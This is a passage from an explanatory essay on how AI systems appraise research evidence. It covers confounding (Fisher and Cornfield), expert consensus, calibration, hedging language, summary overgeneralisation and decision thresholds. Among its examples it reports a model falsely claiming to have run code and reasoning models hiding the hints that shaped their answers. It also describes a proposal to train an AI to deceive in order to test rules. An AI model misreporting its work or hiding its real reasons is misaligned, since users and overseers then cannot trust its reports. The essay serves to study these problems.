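- The same genes might make people want to smoke and make them prone to cancer. In a small set of male twins, 24% of identical pairs had distinctly different smoking habits, compared with 51% of fraternal pairs, which suggested that genes do influence smoking.
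- In Doll and Hill's hospital data, smokers with lung cancer said that they inhaled slightly less often than the other smokers did. If smoke caused the disease, they should have inhaled more.

A careful appraiser would raise most of these points today. Fisher was also a paid consultant to the tobacco industry, which is a reason to check his arguments closely but doesn't show that they were wrong.

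Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered them in 1959. Their most important argument concerned the size of the effect. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that a gene is responsible for the extra cancer. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who carry the gene and p₀ the share of non-smokers who do. The risk of cancer is a without the gene and a + b with it. The ratio of the smokers' risk to the non-smokers' risk is then:

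(a + b × p₁) / (a + b × p₀)

This ratio cannot exceed p₁/p₀. It is closest to p₁/p₀ when a is zero, meaning only carriers get lung cancer, because any other cause adds the same risk to both groups and brings the ratio nearer to 1. So if smokers have nine times the risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among them. If 10% of non-smokers carry it, at least 90% of smokers must. If 12% of non-smokers carry it, the explanation is impossible, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have the gene.

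The heaviest smokers among the British doctors had about 24 times the risk of non-smokers. To explain that, the gene could be present in no more than about 4% of non-smokers, and if it were present in 4%, nearly all heavy smokers would have to carry it. Fisher's twin data showed only that genes had some influence on smoking, not that the gene's frequency differed by nearly that much between the two groups.

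Other facts were also hard to explain by a gene. People who gave up smoking had a lower risk of lung cancer than those who continued, and the disease had become far more common within a few decades, which is too fast for a change in genes. Other studies also contradicted the result on inhaling, finding a higher risk among smokers who inhaled.

Fisher had correctly identified possible biases but had not worked out how large they would need to be to explain the association. An AI system makes the same mistake when it writes "observational study, confounding possible" and lowers its estimate by the same amount whether the risk is 1.2 or 24 times higher. Under GRADE, reviewers can raise the certainty of observational evidence when the effect is very large or increases with the dose.

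The same test has the opposite result for the ten breathing studies. Selective reporting could produce an average of 0.76 from an exercise that does nothing, so it could account for nearly all of the published 0.85. Carter and McCullough's objection to ego depletion was strong for the same reason.

### How to weigh a consensus

A consensus is evidence, so it has a likelihood ratio. Suppose specialists come to accept 80% of true claims of a certain kind and 40% of false ones. Their agreement then doubles the odds, which would raise the probability of the breathing claim from 24% to 39%. If they instead accept only 2% of false claims, their agreement multiplies the odds by 40 and raises the probability to 93%. Nobody has measured these rates for most fields, but asking about them is more useful than asking whether to trust experts in general. A system can estimate them in five steps.

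1. Record a probability and the reasons for it before looking up what experts think. Otherwise the system can't tell how much of its judgement is its own.
2. Trace the consensus back to its data. Six review articles that all cite the same ten small studies provide one set of evidence. If the experts relied mainly on the study that the system has just appraised, their agreement adds only their reading of it.
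3. Ask whether anyone would have noticed a mistake. An engineer who uses a wrong value for the strength of steel will see things break. If a breathing exercise doesn't improve memory, nobody is likely to find out unless a laboratory repeats the study and a journal prints the failure.
4. Look for a published answer to the objection. A system that suspects a hidden gene behind lung cancer should find Cornfield's paper, and should then drop the objection or explain what is wrong with the reply.
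5. Work out how large the suspected flaw would have to be to produce the whole result, and whether a flaw of that size is plausible.

Independent data can outweigh doubts about a single paper. Suppose three other laboratories run preregistered studies of the breathing exercise with 200 people per group, and all three get significant results. If the true difference is 0.3, each study has power of about 0.85, so each success multiplies the odds that the effect is real by 17. All three multiply them by about 4,900, and the original psychologist's hand-marked test no longer matters much.

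However, that figure is right only if the studies share no flaw. If there is a 5% chance that all three laboratories used the same lively instructions and that these alone would produce a significant difference, the combined factor falls from 4,900 to about 13. More studies of the same design can't raise it much further. A study that plays the same recorded instructions to both groups can, because it doesn't share the flaw. The case against smoking was strong partly because it came from hospital comparisons, long-term follow-up, people who had quit and experiments on animals, each of which would have had to be wrong for a different reason.

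It also matters whose consensus it is, because "the experts" may mean an official body, a whole profession or the few dozen people who work on the exact question, and these groups can disagree. The researcher Carl Shulman gave an example in a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Many people expected a COVID-19 vaccine to take years because earlier vaccines had, and they failed to allow for new mRNA technology and a greater willingness to move fast. According to Shulman, people who understood the details were more likely to see that development could go much faster.

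Sometimes the steps don't resolve the conflict. For the ten breathing studies, the system would find one line of evidence, clear signs of selection, little chance that anyone would have noticed an error, and no published answer to the objection. It would have good reason to be much less confident in the claim than the textbooks' wording suggests, but not to call it false, because a real difference of 0.2 could have produced the same published record.

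### Why an AI system is not an independent witness

It may seem that a model's agreement with the experts should add to their credibility, but usually it adds very little. The philosopher Alvin Goldman explained why in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), which discusses how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. Goldman considers the experts' arguments, the number of others who agree, credentials, personal interests and past record. On the number who agree, he points out that a second opinion counts only if it depends on the truth in some way that the first one doesn't. The likelihood ratio for a second opinion is:

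P(second agrees, given that the first accepts the claim and it is true) / P(second agrees, given that the first accepts the claim and it is false)

A disciple who believes whatever a guru says will agree whether the guru is right or wrong, so both probabilities are 1 and the ratio is 1. A thousand such disciples provide no more evidence than the guru alone.

A language model that learned about breathing exercises from textbooks and published studies is in much the same position. If the textbooks accept the claim, the model might accept it 95% of the time whether the claim is true or false, because it has read the same pages in either case. Asking three models from different companies doesn't help much, because all three have probably trained on the same literature. A high score on MedEvidence wouldn't show that a model is more independent, because the answer key comes from published reviews.

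A model's dissent may not be independent either. A model that doubts ego depletion today may be repeating Carter and McCullough, in which case its doubt would be correct but would add nothing to theirs.

A model provides partly independent evidence when it does something whose result depends on the facts and not on what people have written about them. If it re-runs the analysis on the 40 memory scores, the result could contradict the paper. If it calculates that ten successes out of ten should happen 3 times in 100,000, a reader can check the calculation without trusting the model. A model should therefore separate what it worked out from what it remembers, and count only what it worked out as new evidence.

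In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman proposed a way for AI advisers to earn trust on questions that experts have not settled. Developers would choose a few simple reasoning rules, such as correcting for the number of hypotheses tested, and measure how well AI systems that follow them do on questions with known answers. The systems would then apply the same rules to harder questions. The rules must be few because a developer with enough special rules could build in any conclusion. Developers would also train an AI to deceive people while obeying the rules, to test whether the rules allow deception.

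Shulman cited Registered Reports as evidence that one rule can make a large difference. In this format, a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the results. He said that about half of ordinary studies in prestigious journals replicate, while Registered Reports seem to replicate about as well as their reported results imply.

The proposal fits the problem of biased meta-analyses well, because developers could test a rule such as "distrust an average built on too many significant results" on topics where large replications have since produced a better estimate. But Kvarven and colleagues found only 15 such topics, few enough that a rule could do well by luck, and the three existing corrections they tried did not help much.

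Shulman also suggested that rival groups, such as political opponents, could each train an AI to predict accurately and then compare the answers. If the AIs agreed, people who couldn't check the reasoning would still have a good reason to believe the answer, just as they can be more confident about the age of the dinosaurs because scientists of every religion agree on it. Such agreement would be good evidence that neither side had rigged its AI, but in 2010 it would have been much weaker evidence that ego depletion is real, because both sides would have trained their AIs on the same 198 tests.

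### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution*, a document Anthropic uses in training its Claude models, asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs based on evidence and sound reasoning. As of June 2026, the document applies this even to questions on which a government or an official scientific body takes a different view. It also asks Claude to disagree with experts when there is good reason to, and counts deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty.

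The positions of official bodies are often excellent evidence, so a calibrated system will agree with them most of the time. But under the rule, a model must not claim more confidence in an official position than the evidence supports. If a health agency endorsed the breathing exercise because of the ten small studies, Claude should not present the benefit as established.

The rule leaves open how a model can tell whether its reason is good enough. Fisher thought he had good reasons and, as far as anyone knows, was honest about most of his doubts. A model can follow the rule sincerely and still be wrong in the same way, so the rule is only as good as the model's ability to judge evidence. In the biological tests by Igoe and colleagues, Claude Opus 5's stated probabilities did worse than a constant guess of 50%, which suggests that aiming for calibration is not enough to achieve it.

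Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views. Claude talks with so many people that steering them towards its opinions could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make everyone's views more alike. Claude can still say that a claim is false, but this request favours answers that help people weigh the evidence themselves. Claude can meet both requests by giving its estimate along with the calculation behind it. The requests conflict when the user wants only a verdict, because a mistaken dissent then reaches many people who cannot check it.

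OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, under the new version, models should be open about what they know and don't know. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version keeps the principle that models should approach questions objectively. A user can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like to hear. Under that principle, a user who is plainly hostile to official science and a user who trusts it should get the same probability for the breathing claim.

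Both companies acknowledge that their models do not always behave as these documents describe. Written examples may not settle the difficult cases either. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do when the right answer is unclear. A useful example would pair two cases in which a critic raises a sound objection to an accepted claim, such as Fisher's objection on smoking and Carter and McCullough's on ego depletion. The model would have to work out which critic to believe from the evidence available at the time.

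## Stating the doubt and the reasons for it

An AI system can estimate a sensible probability for the breathing claim and still mislead the person who asked, because that person sees only the wording of the answer and will use it to decide whether to believe the claim. For example, "Breathing exercises may improve memory, but more research is needed" fits a probability of 5% as well as one of 60%.

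### What a useful statement contains

A statement of doubt about a finding should include:

- The exact claim. "A few minutes of breathing improves students' recall of a word list straight afterwards" can turn out right or wrong, while "breathing is good for memory" is too vague to test.
- A probability, with a range that shows how far it would move under other reasonable assumptions.
- The strongest reason for the doubt. A list of eight limitations doesn't tell the reader which one matters.
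- What the system checked and what it didn't.
- How the verdict differs from expert opinion, and why.
- The evidence that would change it.

For the breathing study, the range comes mostly from the prior. The exact p-value allows a likelihood ratio of at most 2.9. Suppose the system cuts this to 2 because the psychologist marked the tests by hand and registered no plan. Priors of 5%, 10% and 30% then give posteriors of about 10%, 18% and 46%. The system can report 18% and add that someone who found the idea more plausible beforehand could reasonably go as high as 46%.

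A list of checks is useless if the system didn't do them. In April 2025, the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code it had no way to run. A system that says it recalculated a p-value should therefore show the calculation.

The system should also say which part of the claim it doubts. The groups might not really differ, the difference might be smaller than published, something other than breathing might have caused it, or it might not occur in other people. Each doubt lowers the probability of any claim that depends on that part. Suppose a system gives a 30% chance that the groups would still differ if the psychologist repeated the same procedure with thousands of people. If they would, it gives a 60% chance that breathing is the cause, rather than livelier instructions or drowsiness in the quiet group. It should then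 give the claim that the exercise improves memory a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%. If an effect in students has a 50% chance of appearing in patients in their seventies, the probability that the exercise improves those patients' memory is 9%.

Each doubt also calls for a different study. A study with more participants would help show whether there is a difference and how large it is, but not what causes it. Playing the same recording to both groups would remove the difference in instructions, and testing older people would show whether the effect extends to them.

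### "No good evidence" and "evidence of no effect"

Suppose a second laboratory repeats the breathing study with 20 people per group and finds a difference of 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.44 to 0.84. A third laboratory tests 2,000 people per group and finds 0.01, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.07. Neither result is significant, so a system that reports only significance will describe both as "no effect".

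The second laboratory has shown almost nothing, because its result is compatible with both a large benefit and a moderate harm. If a study of that size has a power of 0.35, a non-significant result lowers the probability that a claim is true from 10% to only about 7%. The third laboratory has good evidence that any effect is too small to matter. DeepSeek V3 confused the two situations when it answered "no difference" about a trial of school coronavirus testing in which many results were missing.

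"There is no evidence" can also mean that nobody has looked. If nobody has tested the exercise on older patients, "there is no evidence that it helps older patients" is true, but a patient can't learn from it whether the exercise would help. A system can avoid the ambiguity by writing "nobody has tested this", "the studies are too small to tell" or "large studies rule out an effect above 0.1".

### Errors and accusations

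A mistake in a paper is not by itself evidence of dishonesty. Nuijten and colleagues reported in 2016 that about half of the psychology papers they checked by computer contained at least one p-value that did not match its test statistic. In about one paper in eight, the mismatch could have changed whether a result counted as significant. Most of these mismatches are probably typing or rounding mistakes.

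If 1 paper in 100 is fraudulent, and mismatches are five times as common in fraudulent papers as in honest ones, then finding a mismatch raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about 5%. A system that writes "the author manipulated the p-value" whenever it finds a mismatch would falsely accuse someone about 19 times in 20.

If the breathing paper printed t(38) = 2.05 with p = 0.02, the system could write, "The reported t-value gives p = 0.047, not 0.02. A one-sided test would explain the difference, but the paper doesn't mention one." Words such as "massaged" or "conveniently" would add a claim about the psychologist's intentions, which the arithmetic can't support. Even when the signs are stronger, such as identical blocks of scores in both groups, the system should describe the pattern and leave the question of intent to people who can ask for the original records.

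### Three verdicts on the breathing study

The first verdict is overconfident:

> Yes, breathing exercises improve memory. The study found a large effect (0.67 standard deviations), and with p = 0.04 there is only a 4% chance that the result is a fluke.

It misreads the p-value, repeats the published effect size without allowing for exaggeration, and generalizes a result from 40 students to everyone. The misreading also makes the stated probability less accurate: if the claim has an 18% chance of being true, a system that assigns it a 96% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.76, compared with 0.15 for one that assigns it 18% (lower is better).

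The second verdict is so cautious that it is useless:

> The study's findings are promising, but it has some limitations, including its sample size, so the results should be treated with caution. Breathing exercises may help some people, but more research is needed.

Every sentence in the verdict is defensible, but nearly every one would also be true of a study with 2,000 people per group. The verdict would be much the same whether the evidence was strong or weak, so the reader learns almost nothing about this study from it. Nobody could score it for accuracy either, because no later result could prove it wrong.

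A good verdict is longer, but a reader in a hurry can stop after two sentences:

This study is weak evidence that a few minutes of breathing improves students' memory. I put the chance that it does at about 18%, or anywhere from 10% to 46% depending on how plausible the idea seemed beforehand. The main problem is that the study had only 20 people per group, so p = 0.04 can multiply the odds by three at most. The psychologist also marked the tests knowing who had done the exercise. If the effect is real, it is probably nearer 0.3 standard deviations than 0.67. I recalculated the p-value and it is correct, but I haven't seen the 40 scores or any plan written in advance. Textbooks present the effect as more certain, but they rely on ten small studies that all succeeded, which suggests that failures went unpublished. A preregistered study with 200 people per group, recorded instructions and computer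 marking would move my estimate to about 79% if it succeeded and about 3% if it failed.

A reader who disagrees with this verdict can see which part they dispute. Someone who thinks the prior should be 30% can revise the estimate to 46% and accept the rest, and someone who finds a registered plan can report that it fills one of the gaps.

The last sentence also allows a check on the system's consistency. If the true difference is 0.3, the new study would have power of about 0.85, so its overall chance of success is 0.18 × 0.85 + 0.82 × 0.05, or about 19%. The average of the two future estimates, weighted by how likely each outcome is, must equal the present estimate:

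0.19 × 79% + 0.81 × 3% ≈ 18%

A system contradicts itself if it gives an estimate of 18% now but would give 60% after a success and 15% after a failure. The two later estimates, weighted by the chance of each outcome, should average 18%, but with a 19% chance of success they average about 24%.

### Words and numbers

In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a senior official in the office that produced the estimate, had meant a probability of about 65%. His colleagues had agreed on the phrase, but when he asked what they had meant by it, their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

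*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reviews later research on such phrases. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 studies of 52 expressions and found that different groups of people broadly agreed on what most of them meant, with "possible" as the notable exception. Five terms ("very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely") overlap enough in meaning across studies to serve as a standard scale in medicine and intelligence work, though "possible" is an odd inclusion given that disagreement. The groups also agreed only on average, so two individual readers can still differ as much as Kent's colleagues did.

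Negative wording makes the problem worse, because people translate negative expressions into numbers less precisely than positive ones, regardless of the average number they give. This matters for judging research because most statements of doubt are negative.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its terms fixed meanings. The main ones are:

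| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC also rates its confidence in a finding on a separate scale, based on the quality and consistency of the evidence. An AI system can do something similar by giving both a probability and a range.

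A fixed scale does not guarantee that readers use it. Budescu and colleagues tested sentences from IPCC reports on people in 24 countries. Readers took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, and interpreted them more accurately when the sentence also gave the numerical range. Even a reader who knows the scale learns little from "unlikely", which covers the breathing claim at 18% as well as claims at 2% and 30%.

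Language models can distort these words too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* reports that models convert them to numbers broadly as people do, but that a model's prior estimate of whether a statement is true shifts the number it assigns. If a reviewer calls the breathing effect "unlikely", a model summarising the review may take the word to mean 35% when the reviewer meant 15%, because the model has read many favourable articles. The reviewer could reduce this risk by giving a number.

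Numbers also have weaknesses. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) compares percentages, labels and natural language as ways to show a chatbot's confidence. It cites evidence from before chatbots that percentages can improve people's performance and help them trust a system to the right degree, but also evidence that people find them hard to interpret and act on. A figure of 18.3% would suggest more precision than any judgement of the breathing study can have.

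Expressing confidence in numbers is not much harder for a model to learn than expressing it in words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained some versions of OLMo 2, an openly available model, to use numbers and others to use words, and the two kinds performed comparably. A system could therefore work out a number first and then choose words to suit the reader. For most findings, giving both is a good compromise, as in "unlikely, about one chance in five", because the number makes the meaning of the word clear.

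### How readers respond to doubt

In an experiment published in 2024, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted it less, agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly. They seem to have improved because they accepted fewer of the engine's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

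The two phrasings also differ in meaning, since "I'm not sure" describes a limit of the system and "it's not clear" describes the evidence. Most of the doubt about the breathing study comes from the evidence, because even a perfect judge with only this paper would be unsure. So "it's not clear" may be the more accurate phrasing, even though readers tend to ignore it. The good verdict above uses both, giving a first-person estimate and then a reason from the study.

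A small change of phrase can also have a very large effect. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer depending on how it began:

| Opening words | Share of people relying on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's" | 0% |
| "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's" | 8% |
| "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess" | 16% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
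| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty confident it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 readings per phrase, so a gap such as 52% against 68% could be chance, but the gap between 8% and 84% could not. About two-thirds of people relied on "I would answer it's", though the phrase expresses no particular confidence. A system that expresses no doubt will therefore get a good deal of trust by default, while one that says "I'm not entirely sure" may lose nearly all of it, even when its answer has an 80% chance of being right.

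People also tend to overestimate the accuracy of AI answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues asked people to read a model's explanation and estimate how likely its answer was to be correct. People's estimates were too high, and longer explanations raised them further without making the answers more accurate.

The researchers then varied how much doubt the explanations expressed. Among explanations whose wording matched the model's confidence, people's estimates were closer to the real accuracy of all three models, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers selected the matching explanations after an experiment in which wording and confidence did not always match. No participant had used a system whose wording consistently matched its confidence. People might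 learn to trust such wording more, or might stop noticing it.

A three-page appraisal of the breathing study may convince readers simply because it is long. The system should therefore give its estimate and main reason first, and save the detailed checks for readers who ask.

The position of a warning matters too. *U-Lens* (2026), which studies long AI answers, separates three tasks for the reader: finding the uncertain part, evaluating it and deciding what to do. A single caveat at the top of a long appraisal helps with none of them, because the reader can't tell which sentences it applies to.

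But marking individual words may not help either. In a large experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues on individual words or word fragments, on the relations an answer stated, and on the answer as a whole. Cues on individual words made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at spotting its errors. Cues on relations led people to click fewer links and search the web less. These people also reported relying more on the AI and its information about uncertainty, although they did not agree with its answers more often.

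A detailed statement of doubt can discourage the checking it is meant to prompt, perhaps because the reader assumes that the system has already found everything worth questioning. It may be better to give the reader a specific check, such as "look in the methods section for who marked the tests", but the experiment did not test this alternative.

If a system stays silent when unsure instead of stating its doubt, it can withhold many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) describes a model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding uncertain answers, it would have to withhold more than half of its correct ones. Out of 100 questions, it would give fewer than 38 correct answers instead of 75. If it stated its doubt honestly, readers could have the other correct answers too, as long as they took the warnings seriously.

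Developers also have reasons to avoid doubt. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that standard training and tests reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, because a guess is sometimes right. *Relying on the Unreliable* found that human raters, whose ratings developers use to train models, tended to mark down answers that expressed uncertainty. Developers adjust the tone between versions too. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced in March that GPT-5.3 Instant would use fewer unnecessary caveats and less "overly declarative phrasing". A model may therefore sound more or less certain about the breathing study after an update, even though the study has not changed.

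### Summaries that claim more than the study

A system can also overstate a finding without saying how confident it is. Suppose the breathing paper reports that "students in the breathing group recalled more words". Summarizing this as "breathing exercises improve memory" leaves out the students, presents a past result as a general truth and treats recall of one word list as memory as a whole. The system might go further and suggest "try a breathing exercise before your exam", which is advice the psychologist never tested.

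Peters and Chin-Yee looked for such changes in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals, even when asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking for accuracy seems to have made the problem worse, with roughly twice as many overgeneralised conclusions as a plain request for a summary.

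A broader sentence is sometimes justified. If earlier research shows that an effect is much the same in all adults, "adults" may be a fair replacement for "240 adults in Ohio". But the reader of a summary can't tell whether the model had such a reason or just dropped the detail.

The tested models are no longer current. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 and scheduled GPT-4.5 for withdrawal in June. The problem may remain, because newer models in the test tended to generalise more than older ones. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest reducing the randomness of the models' output and testing them for this fault before release.

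A system can also compare each sentence of its summary with the paper. It should check who took part, what the researchers measured and when, and whether the verb expresses a difference, a cause or a recommendation. If the sentence is broader than the paper on any of these, the system should narrow it or give evidence for the broader version. Narrowing "breathing exercises improve memory" to "the breathing group scored higher on one memory test that day" changes a claim with at most an 18% chance of being true into one that is almost certainly true.

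### OpenAI's rule on expressing uncertainty

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) advises a model to express uncertainty whenever that would or should influence the user's behaviour. The need is greater when the model is less sure and when a wrong answer could do more harm. A student choosing how to spend five minutes before an exam would therefore need less warning about the breathing study than a clinic planning to replace a memory treatment with the exercise.

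The document ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. It doesn't specify how much better each outcome is than the next, and the right behaviour depends on those differences. Suppose the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.7, 0, −0.5 and −2 points. A model should then answer confidently if it has more than an 83% chance of being right, hedge if the chance is between 42% and 83%, and decline to answer if it is lower. If a confident wrong answer is worth −5 points instead of −2, the threshold for answering confidently rises to 94%.

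The ranking suits questions with a known answer, such as the population of Paraguay (one of OpenAI's examples), better than it suits the breathing study. The reader asked how far to believe that study's finding, and the probability itself, about 18%, is the complete answer. If the model instead says "No, the exercise doesn't improve memory", it should hedge, because that statement has an 82% chance of being right.

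Under the same version, models should use conversational phrases such as "I think" and "it might be", and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user or developer asks for them. This default is defensible because most people asking a chatbot a quick question don't want a probability. Models' percentages can also be badly calibrated, as Igoe and colleagues found with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a precise-looking figure could make a poor estimate seem more reliable than it is.

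The default of expressing doubt in words rather than numbers works poorly for judging findings. "It might be" can mean almost any probability, and nobody can measure the calibration of a system that never gives a number. A company that builds a tool for appraising research can override the default by asking for percentages in its instructions to the model, and users can also ask for a number.

OpenAI has since revised the document at least three times. The August 2026 version clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to the company's release notes. The clarification applies to questions such as "Why do breathing exercises improve memory?", which assume the claim in doubt. Infobae reports that the October 2026 version dropped most of the detailed guidance on style because OpenAI wants models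 to adapt to each user's preferences. That version may also have dropped the advice against percentages, which is partly about style.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A model may write that it doubts the breathing study because the groups were small, when the doubt comes from the name of the journal. The explanation would look the same in either case. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what produced the answer.

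People give unfaithful explanations too. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but they explained their choices by the stockings' quality, and none mentioned position.

Turpin and colleagues found something similar in language models in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by solved examples rearranged so that the right answer was always "A". The models chose "A" more often, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern.

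A model that reasons at length before answering does not necessarily reveal more of what influenced its answer. Anthropic researchers tested two such models in 2025 by adding hints to questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it. Both models are old now, but a model judging research could make the same omission, adopting a professor's opinion of the breathing study and presenting it as its own analysis of the sample size.

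Changing one feature of a paper at a time helps to tell whether an AI system is reasoning or only matching features. It can also test whether the reasons the system gives for its doubt are the real ones.

1. Ask the system for a probability and its reasons.
2. Change a feature that it named as a reason, and leave everything else alone as far as possible.
3. Change a feature that it didn't name and that shouldn't matter, such as the journal.
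4. Repeat each version several times in new sessions, and compare the averages.

Suppose the system gives the breathing study 18% and names the small groups as its main reason, followed by the hand-marked tests. A tester might get these results, which are invented:

| Change to the paper | Named as a reason? | New probability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 people per group, same difference | Yes, the main one | 21% |
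| A computer marks the tests | Yes | 25% |
| A famous journal instead of an obscure one | No | 38% |

If group size were the system's main reason, as it stated, the larger groups should have raised its estimate steeply, but they hardly changed it. The journal had the most effect, although the system never mentioned it. Howell and colleagues found a similar influence when they changed only the authors' universities. If the researcher also collects the model's reasons, the same experiment can test whether those reasons match what affected the verdict.

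The repeats are necessary because answers vary by chance. If a system's answers to the same question have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, comparing two averages of ten answers each can reveal a change of about 9 points or more. The rise from 18% to 21% would then be too small to distinguish from chance, while the rise to 38% would be clear.

Some features can't be changed alone. Raising the sample size while keeping the difference at 0.67 also lowers the p-value, and keeping p at 0.04 means shrinking the difference to about 0.2. The tester should try both versions. In the second, the system's probability estimate should barely rise. If it rises a lot, the system is probably treating "large sample" as a mark of quality without working out what the numbers mean. A model may also notice that a paper looks altered, for instance if a famous journal seems unlikely to publish a study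 of 40 students, and respond to that rather than to the changed feature.

An unfaithful reason, one that didn't influence the model's verdict, can still be a good reason to doubt a finding. The breathing groups are too small whether or not their size influenced the model, and a reader can check that without trusting the model. But an unfaithful reason misleads the reader about what would change the verdict. If the authors add 360 participants and the estimate stays at 21%, the reason wrongly implied that better evidence would lead to a different estimate.

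A partial remedy is for the system to state its inputs and have a short program calculate the probability. For example, a prior of 10% and a likelihood ratio of 2 give 18%. The answer then follows from the stated numbers, and a reader can replace either one. Hidden influences can still affect the choice of inputs, since a model biased against the journal may choose a prior of 5% instead of 10%. The tester can locate such an influence by repeating the experiment on the inputs and checking whether the prior changes with the name of the journal.

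## Acting on an AI's verdict in review, policy and public debate

Two people can agree that the breathing claim has an 18% chance of being true and still act differently, because a mistake would do much more harm to a clinic's patients than to a student with a few minutes to spare before an exam.

### What a verdict can justify

The more harm an action does when the AI system is wrong, the stronger the evidence for it should be.

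- A query to the authors needs only a specific discrepancy, such as a t-value that doesn't match its p-value. A mistaken query costs the authors a few minutes.
- A human check makes sense when the system gives a reason that a person can test and the answer would matter to someone.
- A replication suits doubts about the effect rather than the arithmetic. It is worth paying for only if at least one possible result would change what people do.
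- A public warning normally needs a problem that a person has confirmed, unless waiting would be dangerous.
- Rejection needs a confirmed problem that the authors cannot fix by correcting the paper or narrowing its claim.
- A change of policy needs an assessment of all the relevant evidence, because a policy seldom depends on one paper.

The human check matters because AI systems still miss errors and raise false alarms. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* reports the finding in its title from a comparison of ways to assess reproducibility in social science. The economist Alexis Akira Toda asked several models to check four published theory papers, each containing an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI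 find errors in economics papers?* (2026). Toda still thinks a competent person working with a leading model can do better than current peer review.

Suppose an AI system re-runs the breathing study and gives a 30% chance that someone mislabelled the groups in the data file, which would make the published difference wrong. The journal's editor can do nothing, ask a statistician to check the file, warn readers immediately or retract the paper. Assume that the check means a loss of 5 points, a warning about a sound paper 40, and the retraction of a sound paper 100. If the error is real, leaving it uncorrected means a loss of 30 points, because some people will waste time on the exercise. A warning or a retraction prevents that loss.

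In a second version, a clinic is about to replace its memory treatment with the exercise. An uncorrected error would now do 200 points of harm, half of it before the statistician finishes.

| Action at a 30% chance of error | Expected cost, ordinary case | Expected cost, clinic about to act |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.3 × 30 = 9 | 0.3 × 200 = 60 |
| Check first, then warn if necessary | 5 | 5 + 0.3 × 100 = 35 |
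| Warn readers immediately | 0.7 × 40 = 28 | 0.7 × 40 = 28 |
| Retract immediately | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 |

The editor should check first in the ordinary case and warn immediately in the urgent one. Retraction is the worst choice in both. Compared with doing nothing, a warning is worthwhile if the probability of an error exceeds:

cost of a false warning / (cost of a false warning + cost of an uncorrected error)

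The threshold is 40/70, or 57%, in the ordinary case and 40/240, or 17%, in the urgent one.

These thresholds assume the 30% is calibrated. If only 10% of such alarms turn out to be right, then in the urgent case checking first loses 15 points and warning immediately loses 36, so the editor should wait for the statistician after all.

### Checking a paper and ranking its worth

Editors of a journal with thousands of submissions may want to turn an AI system's doubts into a score and use it to decide which papers deserve attention. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman argues that doing this needs far more justification than developers usually give.

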